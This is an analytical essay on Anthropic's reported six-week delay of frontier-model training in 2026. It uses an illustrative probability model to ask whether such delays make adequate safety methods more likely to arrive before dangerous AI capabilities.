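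On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident prompted the decision, according to the announcement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models and is moving technical staff to safety work.

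Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, during the delay. But the company had told investors in a 26 October filing that it had postponed the training by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that the company moved something in its schedule.

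The pauses show that progress in 2026 had setbacks, but they were too short to change the trend much. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a six-week delay leaves that length about 21 per cent shorter than it would otherwise have been. METR's measurements are often too imprecise to detect a difference of that size. One company's pause may not delay the field at all, because rivals can keep setting records.

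Longer interruptions would matter more, and some forecasts explicitly exclude them. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, makes its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. This is a reasonable way to warn people what could happen if nobody slows down, but readers who ignore the condition will expect it too soon. Suppose some capability has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows down, and a 20 per cent chance if somebody does. If there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody slows down, the overall chance is 38 per cent.

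### How delays change the race between capability and safety

A simple model can show when such a delay would help. In this model, a dangerous capability arrives in 5 years on average, and safety methods adequate for it arrive in 7. Each arrival time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 years. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to calculate the chance that the safety methods arrive first.

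Safety comes first if its date minus capability's date is negative. This gap averages 2 years, and its standard deviation is √(8(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the dates. If they are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.83 years. Zero is then 0.71 standard deviations below the average, and a normal variable falls that low 24 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives the other results:

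| Assumption | Chance that safety comes first |
|---|---|
| The dates are independent | 24 per cent |
| The dates have a correlation of 0.8 | 6 per cent |
| Independent, and capability alone slips by two years | 50 per cent |
| Independent, and safety alone slips by two years | 8 per cent |
| Independent, and both slip by two years | 24 per cent |

The effect of a setback depends on whether it mainly slows progress on capability or on safety. A recession that delayed both equally would give everyone more years before the danger arrived, but it would not make safety more likely to arrive first. A forecaster who expects obstacles therefore has no reason to be reassured without knowing which of the two they will slow more.

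The dates for capability and safety would be correlated if the same things, such as better AI research assistants or more computing power, sped up both kinds of work. Capability would still be expected two years earlier on average, but the gap would vary less, so safety would be less likely to come first. Optimists who expect AI to accelerate safety research therefore need it to accelerate safety more than capability. If safety were instead expected two years earlier, the same correlation would raise its chance of coming first to 94 per cent.

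Some of Anthropic's measures are designed to slow capability research without slowing safety research. The company says it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research into making later models more capable, but it exempts work on alignment, security and safety. The Indian Express lists three internal models that finished training between July and October. If Anthropic completes one every month or two, the wait could take up a quarter to a half of the time before the next one, though its researchers could still use the previous model. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work.

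In the model, delaying capability by six weeks raises the chance that safety comes first only from 24 to 25 per cent. If the staff who moved to safety also brought its date forward by six weeks, the chance would be 27 per cent. Delaying capability by five years would raise it to 86 per cent. One of the main disagreements between Amodei and his critics is how much delay safety needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI can be built safely and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He thinks developers should slow down enough to do this, but calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

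In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Nobody has a measure of safety research comparable to METR's time horizons, so neither side can show how far away adequate safety is.

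Lifland has the stronger argument about other countries. The risk depends on when anyone first reaches the dangerous capability, and Amodei himself writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down, even a ten-year American pause would delay that date by only 6 to 12 months, which in the model raises the chance of safety to between 30 and 36 per cent. Lifland therefore thinks very low risk probably requires an international agreement.

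The model leaves out the possibility that delaying capability also delays safety, which would weaken the case for delay. Barak expects researchers to learn how to make AI safe partly by studying and using each new generation of models. If a two-year delay to capability also delayed safety by one year, the chance that safety comes first would be 36 per cent instead of 50. Adequate safety is also unlikely to arrive on a single date, since methods good enough for one AI model may fail on the next.

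The effect of an expected setback depends on which work it would stop. A shortage of computer chips would slow both the training of new models and safety experiments on existing ones. A serious accident may stop capability research and draw people into safety work, as the Hugging Face break-in did for a few weeks at OpenAI. A fall in investment could do the reverse if companies protected the products that earn money and cut safety staff first.
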